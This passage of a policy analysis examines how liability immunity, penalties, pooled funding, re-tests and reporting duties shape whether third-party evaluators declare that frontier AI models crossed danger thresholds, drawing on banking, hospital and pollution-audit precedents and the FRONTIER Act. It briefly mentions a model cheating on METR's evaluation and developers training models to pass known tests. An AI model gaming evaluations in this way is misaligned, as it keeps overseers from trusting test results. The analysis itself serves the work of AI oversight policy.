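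Pennsylvania offers a partial test. The state already gave immunity to people who reported suspected child abuse in good faith. After the Jerry Sandusky scandal at Penn State University, it required more people to report, raised the penalties for failing to report and broadened its definition of abuse. Most of these changes took effect at the end of 2014. Reports of suspected abuse rose from about 29,000 that year to about 44,000 in 2016, and confirmed cases rose from about 3,300 to about 4,600. The confirmation rate fell only slightly, from about 11% to 10%.

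So reports rose by half without much change in the immunity. The additional reports had some value, since they came with about 1,300 more confirmed cases, though the broader definition accounts for an unknown share of those. Families also went through many more investigations that found nothing, a harm the confirmation rate doesn't measure.

### Banks and the boy who cried wolf

The effects of immunity and penalties are easier to separate in the history of bank reports. The safe harbour dates from 1992, and the present system of suspicious activity reports from 1996. Banks and other depository institutions filed about 163,000 reports in 2000 and 288,000 in 2003. In 2004 AmSouth Bank agreed to pay $50 million over its failure to report suspicious activity, and other banks faced large penalties around the same time. By 2005 the annual total had reached 523,000. In the 2023 fiscal year, financial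 institutions of all kinds filed about 4.6 million.

The safe harbour was already more than a decade old when the total nearly doubled between 2003 and 2005. Congress had strengthened it in 2001 by adding the language on contracts, but the same law also expanded banks' duties. The timing suggests that the fines were the main cause of the surge.

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007), Előd Takáts, then an economist at the International Monetary Fund, explained how this could make enforcement worse. In his model, a bank knows more than the government about how suspicious each transaction is and can't fully convey this in a report. The government fines the bank if an unreported transaction turns out to be money laundering. Reporting costs the bank little, so as the fine rises, the bank reports transactions that look less and less suspicious. Once the bank reports everything, the government learns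 nothing from the fact that the bank reported a particular transaction. Investigators with limited time are then no better off than if the bank had reported nothing.

Takáts pointed out that money-laundering prosecutions in the United States had fallen while reports and fines were rising, as the model predicts. This is some evidence for the model, but prosecutions may have fallen because prosecutors had other priorities after 2001. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them in *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) and found that a median of about 4% of reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. This probably understates how often law enforcement uses the reports, since agents can search the database of reports without contacting the bank.

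Takáts proposed lower fines for failing to report and a fee for each report. Banks could keep their immunity, because a small fee makes a bank think before it reports without exposing it to a ruinous lawsuit. For an evaluator, the work of writing up a declaration could serve as the fee. If F were zero but each declaration required $10,000 of extra documentation, an evaluator with M at $50,000 would declare only when the chance of a crossing exceeded 20%.

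AI evaluation also differs from banking in scale. Developers release a modest number of frontier models each year, so a regulator could read every declaration closely. False alarms would still lead officials to discount an evaluator's warnings, but the warnings wouldn't get lost among millions of others. The greater harm would be to developers, whose models would be delayed.

### Hospitals that kept quiet

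The 1986 Act offers immunity with little penalty for silence. It created the National Practitioner Data Bank, which opened in 1990. Hospitals must report to it any disciplinary action that restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days. A hospital that takes such action and doesn't report it can lose its immunity for three years, but the Act doesn't punish a hospital that never disciplines anyone.

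The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2009) examined the results in *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*. Before the data bank opened, the federal government had expected about 5,000 reports of this kind a year and the industry about 10,000. The actual average was about 650. By the end of 2007, nearly half of the country's hospitals had never filed one.

Some hospitals suspended bad doctors for 29 days to avoid the reporting rule, and others let them resign quietly, so low numbers of reports don't prove that hospitals ignored the problem. The Act also gave disciplined doctors a permanent record, which made them more likely to fight the discipline. Immunity didn't change hospitals' dependence on doctors for patients and income, which is much like evaluators' dependence on developers for access and sometimes fees.

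| Law | When the reporter loses protection | Main penalty for silence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse reporting | Varies by state; in California, never for required reports | Usually a criminal charge; sometimes a suit by the child | Millions of reports a year; about 18% of children who got a response were identified as victims |
| Bank safe harbour | Courts disagree on whether good faith is required | Large fines | Reports nearly doubled from 2003 to 2005, long after the immunity began |
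| Hospital discipline | If the committee acted unreasonably | None for failing to discipline | About 650 reports a year, against at least 5,000 expected |

Comparing three laws in three professions is not a controlled experiment. Still, the flood of alarms came where silence was punishable, and the hospital law, which relied mainly on immunity, drew far fewer alarms than its drafters expected. One-way immunity for evaluators, passed on its own, would most resemble the hospital law, so it is more likely to change little than to cause a flood of alarms.

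### When an evaluator does raise too many alarms

Over-warning would still be a problem if the law combined immunity for declaring a crossing with heavy penalties for missing one. The exception for knowingly false declarations would deal with fraud, but it wouldn't help a developer whose model an honest evaluator had misjudged.

A second evaluator could lift mistaken declarations, but it might also lift correct ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 evaluations, suppose the first evaluator has a 29% cut-off, which produces 156 correct declarations and 87 false alarms. If a second team independently repeats the tests with the same cut-off score and lifts every declaration it disagrees with, it would free about 77 of the 87 safe models, but also 35 of the 156 dangerous ones. If a missed crossing is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, this would do more harm than good. The second team should therefore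 have more time or better tests than the first, and should overrule it only on strong evidence.

A fast appeal would let a developer challenge the delay without suing the evaluator who caused it. The bill before Congress includes a similar procedure for emergency orders, which the government could use to stop work on a dangerous model. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The government would bear the burden of justifying the order. A similar hearing on an evaluator's declaration would get a safe model released in weeks instead of the years a lawsuit takes.

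Developers would lose little by giving up the right to sue, since a small evaluator could never cover their losses from a long delay. They would benefit more from a quick hearing.

### What immunity does to the cut-off

The hypothetical evaluator from the earlier calculation faced a 10% chance of a $5 million suit over a false alarm, so F was $500,000. Suppose the developer can still sue, but immunity gets the case dismissed at a cost to the evaluator of $200,000. F then falls to 10% of $200,000, or $20,000, and to $5,000 if the evaluator recovers three-quarters of its costs. The table uses the same assumptions as before about test scores and the number of dangerous models, and again counts each missed crossing as 20 false alarms.

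| Legal terms | F | M | Cut-off | Missed crossings, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 800 | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No immunity | $500,000 | $50,000 | 91% | 160 | 2 | about 3,200 |
| Early dismissal of suits over false alarms | $20,000 | $50,000 | 29% | 44 | 87 | about 970 |
| Early dismissal and fee recovery | $5,000 | $50,000 | 9% | 14 | 235 | about 520 |
| No exposure at all for false alarms | $0 | $50,000 | 0% | 0 | 800 | 800 |
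| Immunity for missed crossings only | $500,000 | $5,000 | 99% | 195 | 0 | about 3,900 |
| Protection for both errors | $20,000 | $5,000 | 80% | 130 | 7 | about 2,600 |

Early dismissal alone cuts missed crossings from 80% to 22% and raises false alarms to 11%. Protecting the evaluator against claims over missed crossings raises missed crossings to about 98%. Protecting it against both kinds of claim is better than no protection in this example, but only because the protection for false alarms is stronger.

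With F at zero, the evaluator declares every time, since a declaration can never cost it anything. The total harm is 800, lower than the 970 for early dismissal, only if everyone keeps obeying an evaluator whose reports contain no information, and they wouldn't for long. For the evaluator to use society's preferred cut-off of 4.8%, F would have to be about $2,500, one-twentieth of M. No legislator could deliberately set F that precisely, but the figure suggests that immunity should leave the evaluator with some small penalty for a mistake. A modest legal bill or a documented retraction would be enough.

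These gains also depend on protecting correct declarations. If the immunity covered defamation and negligence but let the developer sue for breach of confidentiality, a correct declaration might still cost the evaluator $40,000 on average. The cut-off would then be 20,000 / (20,000 + 50,000 − 40,000), or 67%, and the evaluator would miss just over half of the crossings.

Immunity would also make inconclusive reports less attractive. When such a report cost $10,000, the evaluator without immunity preferred it whenever the probability of a crossing was between 20% and 98%. With immunity and F at $20,000, that range shrinks to between 20% and 50%. With F at $5,000, it disappears.

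The actual changes would be smaller than the table's, because real evaluators care about more than lawsuits.

### The immunity clause in the FRONTIER Act

Section 5(q) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give evaluators immunity, but mainly for the wrong error, failing to declare a crossing. The bill would require the largest developers to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO). A licensed IVO would be immune from "all claims for loss" connected with "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it had assessed.

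The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A risk presumably materialises when harm on that scale happens. The typical suit this clause blocks is therefore over a missed crossing, brought by victims who say the IVO should have caught the danger.

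The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that protects makers of emergency vaccines. The plaintiff must show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. Discovery can't begin until the IVO has had a chance to seek dismissal. As a matter of law, an IVO that met its obligations and followed the government's guidance hasn't committed wilful misconduct.

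The immunity has no exception for a hacked company. If an IVO deliberately cleared a dangerous model and the model then destroyed $2 billion of a company's data, the company couldn't sue the IVO. A smaller disaster might leave the IVO more exposed, because $300 million in damage is too small to meet the bill's definition. In that case the immunity apparently wouldn't apply, and the IVO could face an ordinary negligence claim.

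After a false alarm, no catastrophe has happened, so a developer's claim for lost sales does not arise from one materialising. An IVO's lawyer could stress the words "relating to", but the claim would still have to relate to a catastrophe. The clause might protect an IVO when it least needs protection, if a developer sued over a correct warning after the disaster had occurred.

No other section of the introduced bill fills the gap. Developers may impose only narrowly tailored confidentiality requirements on an IVO, which must send its assessment to the government and the developer at the same time. These rules make it hard for a developer to suppress a report, but they don't stop it from suing over the report's conclusions, and the bill doesn't ban retaliation against an IVO. The auditors whom developers must hire each year to check compliance with their frameworks get no immunity. Subcontractors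 take on an IVO's obligations, but the immunity clause doesn't mention them, so a court would have to decide whether they share its protection.

The sponsors may not have considered the problem. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), from the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, describes section 5 without mentioning the immunity. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the June draft that the bill grew out of, had a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers that is not in the bill as introduced.

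There is still a serious case for the clause. A catastrophe that killed hundreds of people could lead to claims against an IVO worth many times its assets, and an insurer might refuse to cover that risk. IVOs might then refuse the riskiest work, as Brundage and colleagues feared. If no qualified organisation will take a licence, nobody will detect any crossings, and a biased evaluator may be better than none. The threat of damages also does little to discipline an organisation that can lose only a few million dollars, and the bill would still let the government revoke the licence of an IVO that verified unsafe models.

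Those arguments justify limiting what an IVO can owe after a catastrophe, but not leaving it fully exposed to lawsuits from a developer that disputes a warning, which could also drive evaluators away. In the table, immunity for missed crossings alone raises the cut-off from 91% to 99%. The threat of losing a licence would lower the cut-off again, perhaps by a lot, but only if the government discovered the error. The simplest fix would be to add one-way immunity to section 5(q) and let victims sue for gross negligence up to a fixed sum. This would limit IVOs' losses and give them a reason to declare a crossing.

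### Whether the clause will survive

A September copy of LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists no action on the bill after its introduction and referral to two House committees on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill's Republican author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December.

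Trahan instead published an outline of revisions on 19 November. The revisions would expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Neither account mentions the immunity clause. The full text hadn't appeared by the end of November, so nobody outside Trahan's office could tell whether she had kept the clause.

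There is time to change the clause. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers meets, has to start again. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that two of the three speakers at a panel in Washington on 1 December didn't expect a comprehensive federal AI law within a year.

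States may act first, and the revised bill would give them more room. As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers concerning outside auditing. That might still allow a state immunity for evaluators, since it wouldn't require anything of developers, but probably not a state ban on retaliation. Trahan's outline would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California could then protect evaluators who declare a crossing, though if Congress also kept section 5(q), those evaluators would still have little to fear from the victims of a catastrophe they missed.

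## Comparing the other remedies

One-way immunity lowers F, the evaluator's exposure from a false alarm. It doesn't raise M, the exposure from a missed crossing, and it can't make a developer hire the evaluator again. Losing that client is part of C, the cost of a correct declaration. Other remedies change F, M or C, or leave less of the decision to the evaluator. Some of them, including one that appears to help evaluators, would make evaluators even more likely to clear a model.

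### Contract terms

A developer can promise in its contract with an evaluator not to sue over findings made in good faith. This lowers F much as immunity does, without new legislation. If the promise also covers confidential reports to a regulator, it lowers C too. The evidence that such a promise would work is indirect. Auditors' warnings changed when liability law changed, so evaluators' findings should also change when a contract they trust reduces their risk of being sued.

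The developer decides whether to offer the promise and can drop it from the next contract. A developer that expects good results has little to lose by signing, but one that is worried about its model has a reason to refuse, so the promise may be missing where it matters most. If a developer narrowed its terms after a declaration, that would be a clear sign of failure, but outsiders would see it only if contracts were public.

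An indemnity against victims' claims is riskier because it lowers M without lowering F, even though it sounds more generous. Like the FRONTIER Act's immunity for missed crossings, it could raise the hypothetical evaluator's cut-off probability from 91% to 99%. It might also be worthless, since a disaster large enough to trigger it could bankrupt the developer. An evaluator should instead ask the developer to pay the legal costs of any suit the developer brings and loses.

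A mutual cap on damages doesn't limit legal fees. If a cap held damages to $100,000 and a defence cost $1 million, a 10% chance of a suit would make F $110,000. The cut-off would fall to 69%, and the evaluator would still miss more than half of crossings.

California may be able to standardise these terms without a new law. Under SB 813, as published by CalMatters, the state's agency must consider whether an IVO is free from the control of the company it assesses, including through "contractual safeguards". The agency could probably treat a promise not to sue as one of those safeguards. Standard terms would also make it harder for a developer to find an evaluator that accepts worse ones.

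### Protecting evaluators from both kinds of claim

A safe harbour protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith auditing, provided the auditor follows established best practices. They add that the protection should not create a "liability gap", in which nobody is liable to injured people.

Early versions of SB 813 show how such a gap could arise. The first version would have given developers a defence against injury claims if an approved private body had certified the model. A later one replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to rebut. Legislators dropped both provisions. If they had kept the first and Congress had also passed the FRONTIER Act's immunity for IVOs, victims of a certified model might have had nobody to sue. The enacted law provides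 only that an audit is relevant, but not conclusive, evidence in a suit over harm from AI.

The dropped clauses would also have made an all-clear more valuable to developers, giving them more reason to prefer a lenient certifier.

A safe harbour that cut both exposures by the same proportion would leave the cut-off unchanged, but it might still persuade evaluators to take risky work that they would otherwise decline. Any further effect would depend on its conditions. If running every recommended test were enough to qualify, an evaluator could run them all, ignore the results, clear the model and still be protected. A better condition would tie protection to the decision itself. The evaluator could record its probability that the model had crossed the threshold before the developer saw a draft, and keep its protection for an all-clear only if that probability was below, say, 5%. Some evaluators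 would be tempted to report a figure just under the limit, which a regulator could detect by looking for a cluster of estimates there.

### Raising the cost of a missed crossing

Legislators could instead give victims a clear right to sue a careless evaluator. Evaluators would then probably declare thresholds crossed more often, since auditors warned less often after California and New Jersey restricted outsiders' claims. But for an evaluator with few assets, a new right matters only if it makes a suit more likely. If it raised the chance of a suit from 1% to 5%, M would be $250,000 and the cut-off would be 67%.

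Licensing has an advantage over lawsuits because a regulator can re-test a cleared model before anyone gets hurt. If a licence is worth $3 million to the evaluator in future work, and random re-tests expose one missed crossing in ten, the threat of losing it adds $300,000 to M and lowers the cut-off from 91% to 59%.

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act would require the government to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the models failed because the developer hadn't made them. Reporting a problem would therefore protect an IVO, much as a going-concern warning protects an auditor.

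Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard that leaves a lot of room for dispute. The bill also sets no fines for IVOs, though it lets regulations require corrective action. If revocation were the only serious punishment, officials might be unwilling to use it in a field with so few qualified organisations. American prosecutors faced a similar problem in 2005, three years after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed. They settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of taking it to trial, and many observers thought they feared losing another large accounting firm. Smaller penalties, such as a fine or a suspension from one kind of testing, would be a more believable threat.

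Heavier penalties can also drive evaluators away or lead them to declare a threshold crossed in almost every case. A regulator should watch for evaluators declining biology or cyber work, and for a rising share of declarations that re-tests don't support. If known misses never led to a sanction, evaluators would soon stop taking the threat of penalties seriously.

### Discipline under the new state laws

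California's two new laws discipline auditors without giving them immunity or creating new damages claims against them. Under SB 813, the agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. It has to consider six matters:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations
- conflicts of interest
- poor documentation
- lapses in cybersecurity
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence

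A missed crossing or a false alarm could fall under the last of these, but the law doesn't mention either. SB 813 also creates no liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard", but an injured person could presumably still cite a missed standard as evidence of negligence. The law doesn't require developers to hire an IVO, so an evaluator that lost the designation would lose only the clients who care about it.

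From 2029, auditors will have to register before selling or conducting audits of the internal controls that state law requires for AI, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer it to the attorney general. Auditors must keep their supporting documents for at least 10 years, which would help anyone who sued them later. Their reports must also describe gaps in evidence and access, which would help them defend themselves. Individuals may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. That rule would have excluded the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic if METR's work had counted as a covered audit, but a capability test before release probably doesn't count.

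The registry could create a new risk for evaluators. Anyone can report misconduct through its website, presumably including a developer's employee who dislikes a finding. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. This is fair, but contesting a complaint takes time and lawyers, so complaints could become a cheap substitute for lawsuits. Immunity "from suit" wouldn't stop such complaints, so a drafter should also tell the agency to dismiss those that merely dispute a good-faith declaration.

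Illinois regulates auditors largely through the developers that hire them. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", and neither side may have a financial interest in the other, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The developer can't make payment depend on the results. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Few such standards exist for frontier AI, so a court would have little basis for judging an auditor's work.

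Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Victims can't sue under it, though they could probably still bring an ordinary negligence claim. The law appears to leave the existing rules on auditors' liability unchanged.

### Duties to report

The FRONTIER Act would also make it illegal for an IVO to stay silent in some situations. The IVO would have seven days to send a supplemental report after determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, its recommended fixes were no longer adequate, or something the developer had told the government was no longer accurate. It would have at most 72 hours to refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce after determining that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

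A duty like this lowers C. Some developers' contracts, including one that OpenAI has published in part, already allow disclosures that the law requires. In American defamation law, the Restatement (Second) of Torts also gives an absolute privilege to anyone whom the law requires to publish a defamatory statement, though not every state has adopted that rule. The duty also raises M if the regulator punishes silence.

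But both of the bill's reporting deadlines start running only when the IVO "determines" something. An evaluator that never reaches a conclusion never has to report, so the duty may have the least effect in uncertain cases, where fear of lawsuits matters most.

The 1995 Reform Act imposed a similar duty on auditors. An auditor that finds serious illegal acts must tell the company's board, and if the board doesn't act, the SEC must be notified. The Act protects the auditor from private suits over what it says in such a report, and the SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to make one. Even so, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, counted only about 30 of these reports by 2003. Many boards may have fixed the problem once the auditor raised it, in which case the duty worked without producing reports. Auditors may also have avoided conclusions that would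 have required a report.

A statute could avoid this ambiguity by tying the duty to something harder to evade, such as a listed test result or any estimate above 10%. The duty would be failing if reports still arrived only after incidents had become public.

### Choosing and paying the evaluator

The best evidence for any of these remedies comes from pollution audits. In Gujarat, India, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system over two years in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

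The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the rest as they were. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies then repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

Auditors under the old system had systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For airborne particles, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting average emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

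Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so their behaviour evidently depended more on the arrangement than on their character. But the experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. A government that copied only the central payment might get a much smaller effect.

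Because the experiment didn't change anyone's right to sue, it supports the view that a client's power to choose and pay its evaluator can distort findings without any threat of a lawsuit. In the formula, the new system mainly lowered C, and the repeat measurements raised M.

AI evaluation differs from pollution auditing in ways that would probably weaken the effect. An engineer can repeat a chimney reading with the same kind of instrument, while two careful evaluators can disagree about what a test of a model means. There is no sign that AI evaluators invent results as the Gujarat auditors did, so there is less dishonesty to remove. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified people, and only a few organisations can test models for biological weapons capabilities. Most importantly, the developer would still control access, and it could be slow to give a strict evaluator passwords or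 answer its questions.

Several 2026 proposals point in this direction. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to "urgently" explore alternatives to companies paying for their own audits. The AI Evaluator Forum asks in its letter for funding that continues after an unflattering finding, and California's expert group suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators itself. A levy on developers, paid into a shared fund, could serve all these aims. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers pay a registration fee, but only to cover the cost of running the register.

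Such a fund needn't be expensive. Forty evaluations a year at $500,000 each (both invented figures) would cost $20 million, or $4 million each for five developers. The bill requires only companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years to hire an IVO, so the levy would be about 0.1% of their annual AI spending. The fund's managers could develop biases of their own, as donors can. To help detect this, the fund could publish how often each evaluator's findings differed from those of re-tests and which developers had delayed or refused access.

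### Leaving less to the evaluator's judgement

Fear of a lawsuit has less influence if the evaluator has fewer choices to make. Before testing begins, the evaluator and a regulator could agree on the tests, the scoring and the result that counts as a crossing. The FRONTIER Act and SB 813 both move towards this by asking applicants to submit their benchmarks and methods in advance, but neither makes the final verdict automatic.

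A rule set in advance would have settled how METR scored GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, but perhaps badly, since METR didn't trust the result of any scoring method. A fixed rule therefore needs to cover tests that give no valid result, such as by treating the model as having crossed the threshold until someone gets one. Developers can also train a model to pass a test they know about. If a model passed the agreed test and then failed a new one of similar difficulty, that would be good evidence of such training.

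An evaluator can report a probability, such as 30%, instead of a verdict and leave the decision to the regulator, who applies whatever cut-off the law sets. An honest estimate is hard to attack as a false statement of fact, so F should fall.

An evaluator could still shade its estimate to please a client. A scoring rule that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts can make this costly. If the evaluator reports a probability r, it pays a penalty of k(1 − r)² if a later re-test finds a crossing and kr² if it doesn't. Its expected penalty, when it believes the probability is p, is

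k[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²]

The evaluator's expected penalty is lowest when the probability it reports, r, equals the probability it believes, p. With k at $100,000, an evaluator that believes the probability is 30% expects to pay $21,000 if it reports 30% and $27,250 if it reports 5%. Understating the probability therefore costs it $6,250. But if the regulator re-tests only one model in ten, the expected cost falls to $625, which is much less than a client is worth. The rule therefore needs frequent re-tests or large penalties.

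Using several evaluators helps only if the rule for combining their findings is right. Suppose three evaluators each use the 91% cut-off and test independently, so that each misses 80% of crossings. The group misses 51% if one declaration is enough, but 90% if it needs a majority, which is worse than a single evaluator. Real evaluators would also miss some of the same crossings, since a model that hides an ability from one may hide it from all three. An evaluator might also be less careful if it expected the others to catch a crossing. Sealed reports to the regulator would help, because the developer wouldn't know which evaluator to punish.

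### Letting a public authority declare

The evaluator could supply the evidence and leave the formal declaration to the government. Lawsuits would then hardly influence the decision. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for negligence, excludes claims for defamation, misrepresentation and interference with contracts, as well as claims over officials' policy judgements. A developer could still ask a court to overturn the decision, but that lawsuit couldn't bankrupt the agency.

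Aviation has a version of this arrangement. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations, while the Department of Transportation decides what to require. The department must answer each recommendation within 90 days, and nobody may use the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages. Similar rules for AI would keep an evaluator's report out of damages suits and stop officials from quietly ignoring it. But the board has public funding and a legal right to inspect wreckage, while AI evaluators mostly depend on invitations.

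Officials have their own biases, which depend on who complains. Electricity regulators with short terms appear to have favoured the power companies. The US Food and Drug Administration faces the opposite pressure, because people injured by a bad drug are usually much easier to find than people harmed by a delayed one. Critics have long argued that this makes it too slow to approve drugs. An AI authority could develop either bias.

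The FRONTIER Act gives the government only part of this role. Only the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order, and only for an imminent catastrophic risk, after consulting the official who oversees IVOs. The developer's framework would still govern decisions about whether a model had crossed an ordinary threshold. Legislators who wanted an official declaration would have to provide for one in the bill and set a deadline for it. If officials then left evidence unanswered for months, that would show that political pressure or a lack of staff had replaced lawsuits as the reason for silence.

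| Remedy | Cost it changes | Evidence | Likely failure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to sue | Lowers F, and C if it covers confidentiality | Indirect, from auditing | The developer withdraws it | Narrower terms after a declaration |
| Indemnity against victims' claims | Lowers M | Indirect, from auditing | Encourages clearing | Indemnified evaluators declare less often |
| Conditional safe harbour | Lowers F and M | No direct test | Box-ticking; victims can't recover from anyone | Estimates cluster just below the limit |
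| Victims' suits, fines or loss of licence | Raises M | Auditing; fines on banks | Evaluators leave, or officials won't punish them | Declined work; no sanctions after known misses |
| Duty to report | Lowers C; raises M if enforced | Mixed | Evaluators avoid reaching a conclusion | Reports arrive only after incidents |
| Outside assignment and pooled pay | Lowers C | Gujarat experiment, with repeat measurements | Developers obstruct access | Strict evaluators wait longer for access |
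| Fixed rules, probabilities, several evaluators | Lowers F; leaves less room for bias | Mostly theoretical | Models trained to the test; shared blind spots | Models pass the agreed test and fail a new one |
| Declaration by a public authority | Largely removes F and M from the decision | Mixed, from other regulators | Political pressure or delay | Evidence goes unanswered |

### Choosing for a small evaluator with one main client

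A hypothetical nonprofit evaluator has $5 million and gets most of its income from one developer. A statute requires it to report crossings to a regulator, but nobody re-tests the models it clears. Its exposure to lawsuits is the same as in the earlier examples. If it declares a crossing, rightly or wrongly, there is also a 20% chance that the developer will drop it, which would cost it $1 million.

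That last risk adds $200,000 to both F and C. F is then $700,000, C is $200,000 and M is $50,000. Since C is larger than M, the evaluator never declares a crossing, whatever the statute requires. The table adds remedies to the duty. It uses the earlier figures for test scores, immunity and re-tests, and again counts a missed crossing as equivalent to 20 false alarms.

| Added to the duty | F | C | M | Cut-off | Missed crossings, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 800 | Total harm |
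|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $700,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 | Never declares | 200 | 0 | 4,000 |
| One-way immunity | $220,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 | Never declares | 200 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Outside assignment and pooled pay | $500,000 | $0 | $50,000 | 91% | 160 | 2 | about 3,200 |
| Re-tests and loss of licence | $700,000 | $200,000 | $350,000 | 82% | 136 | 6 | about 2,700 |
| Immunity and re-tests | $220,000 | $200,000 | $350,000 | 59% | 91 | 24 | about 1,800 |
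| Pooled pay and re-tests | $500,000 | $0 | $350,000 | 59% | 90 | 25 | about 1,800 |
| Immunity and pooled pay | $20,000 | $0 | $50,000 | 29% | 44 | 87 | about 970 |
| All three | $20,000 | $0 | $350,000 | 5% | 8 | 317 | about 480 |

Immunity alone doesn't reduce harm here, because the risk of losing the client is enough to keep the evaluator quiet. Immunity combined with pooled pay reduces harm more than any other pair of remedies. Re-tests are the best single addition, but they threaten small evaluators already under pressure from their clients, which might leave the field. If re-tests caught three in ten missed crossings instead of one in ten, total harm with re-tests alone would fall to about 1,500, still well above the total with immunity and pooled pay.

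A legislator should therefore start with immunity and pooled pay, and add re-tests once the evaluator no longer depends on the developer. If pooled pay needs a law that won't pass soon, a donor could guarantee the client's share of the evaluator's budget for several years. That would protect the evaluator's income, but not its access to the next model.

An inconclusive report could still undo the effect of these remedies. If such a report costs the evaluator $10,000 and lets the developer release the model, the evaluator prefers it whenever the probability of a crossing is between 3% and 50%, even with all three remedies in place. The statute should require the evaluator to give the regulator a probability and should leave the declaration to the regulator. Developers would also need a fast hearing, because a 5% cut-off produces so many false alarms.
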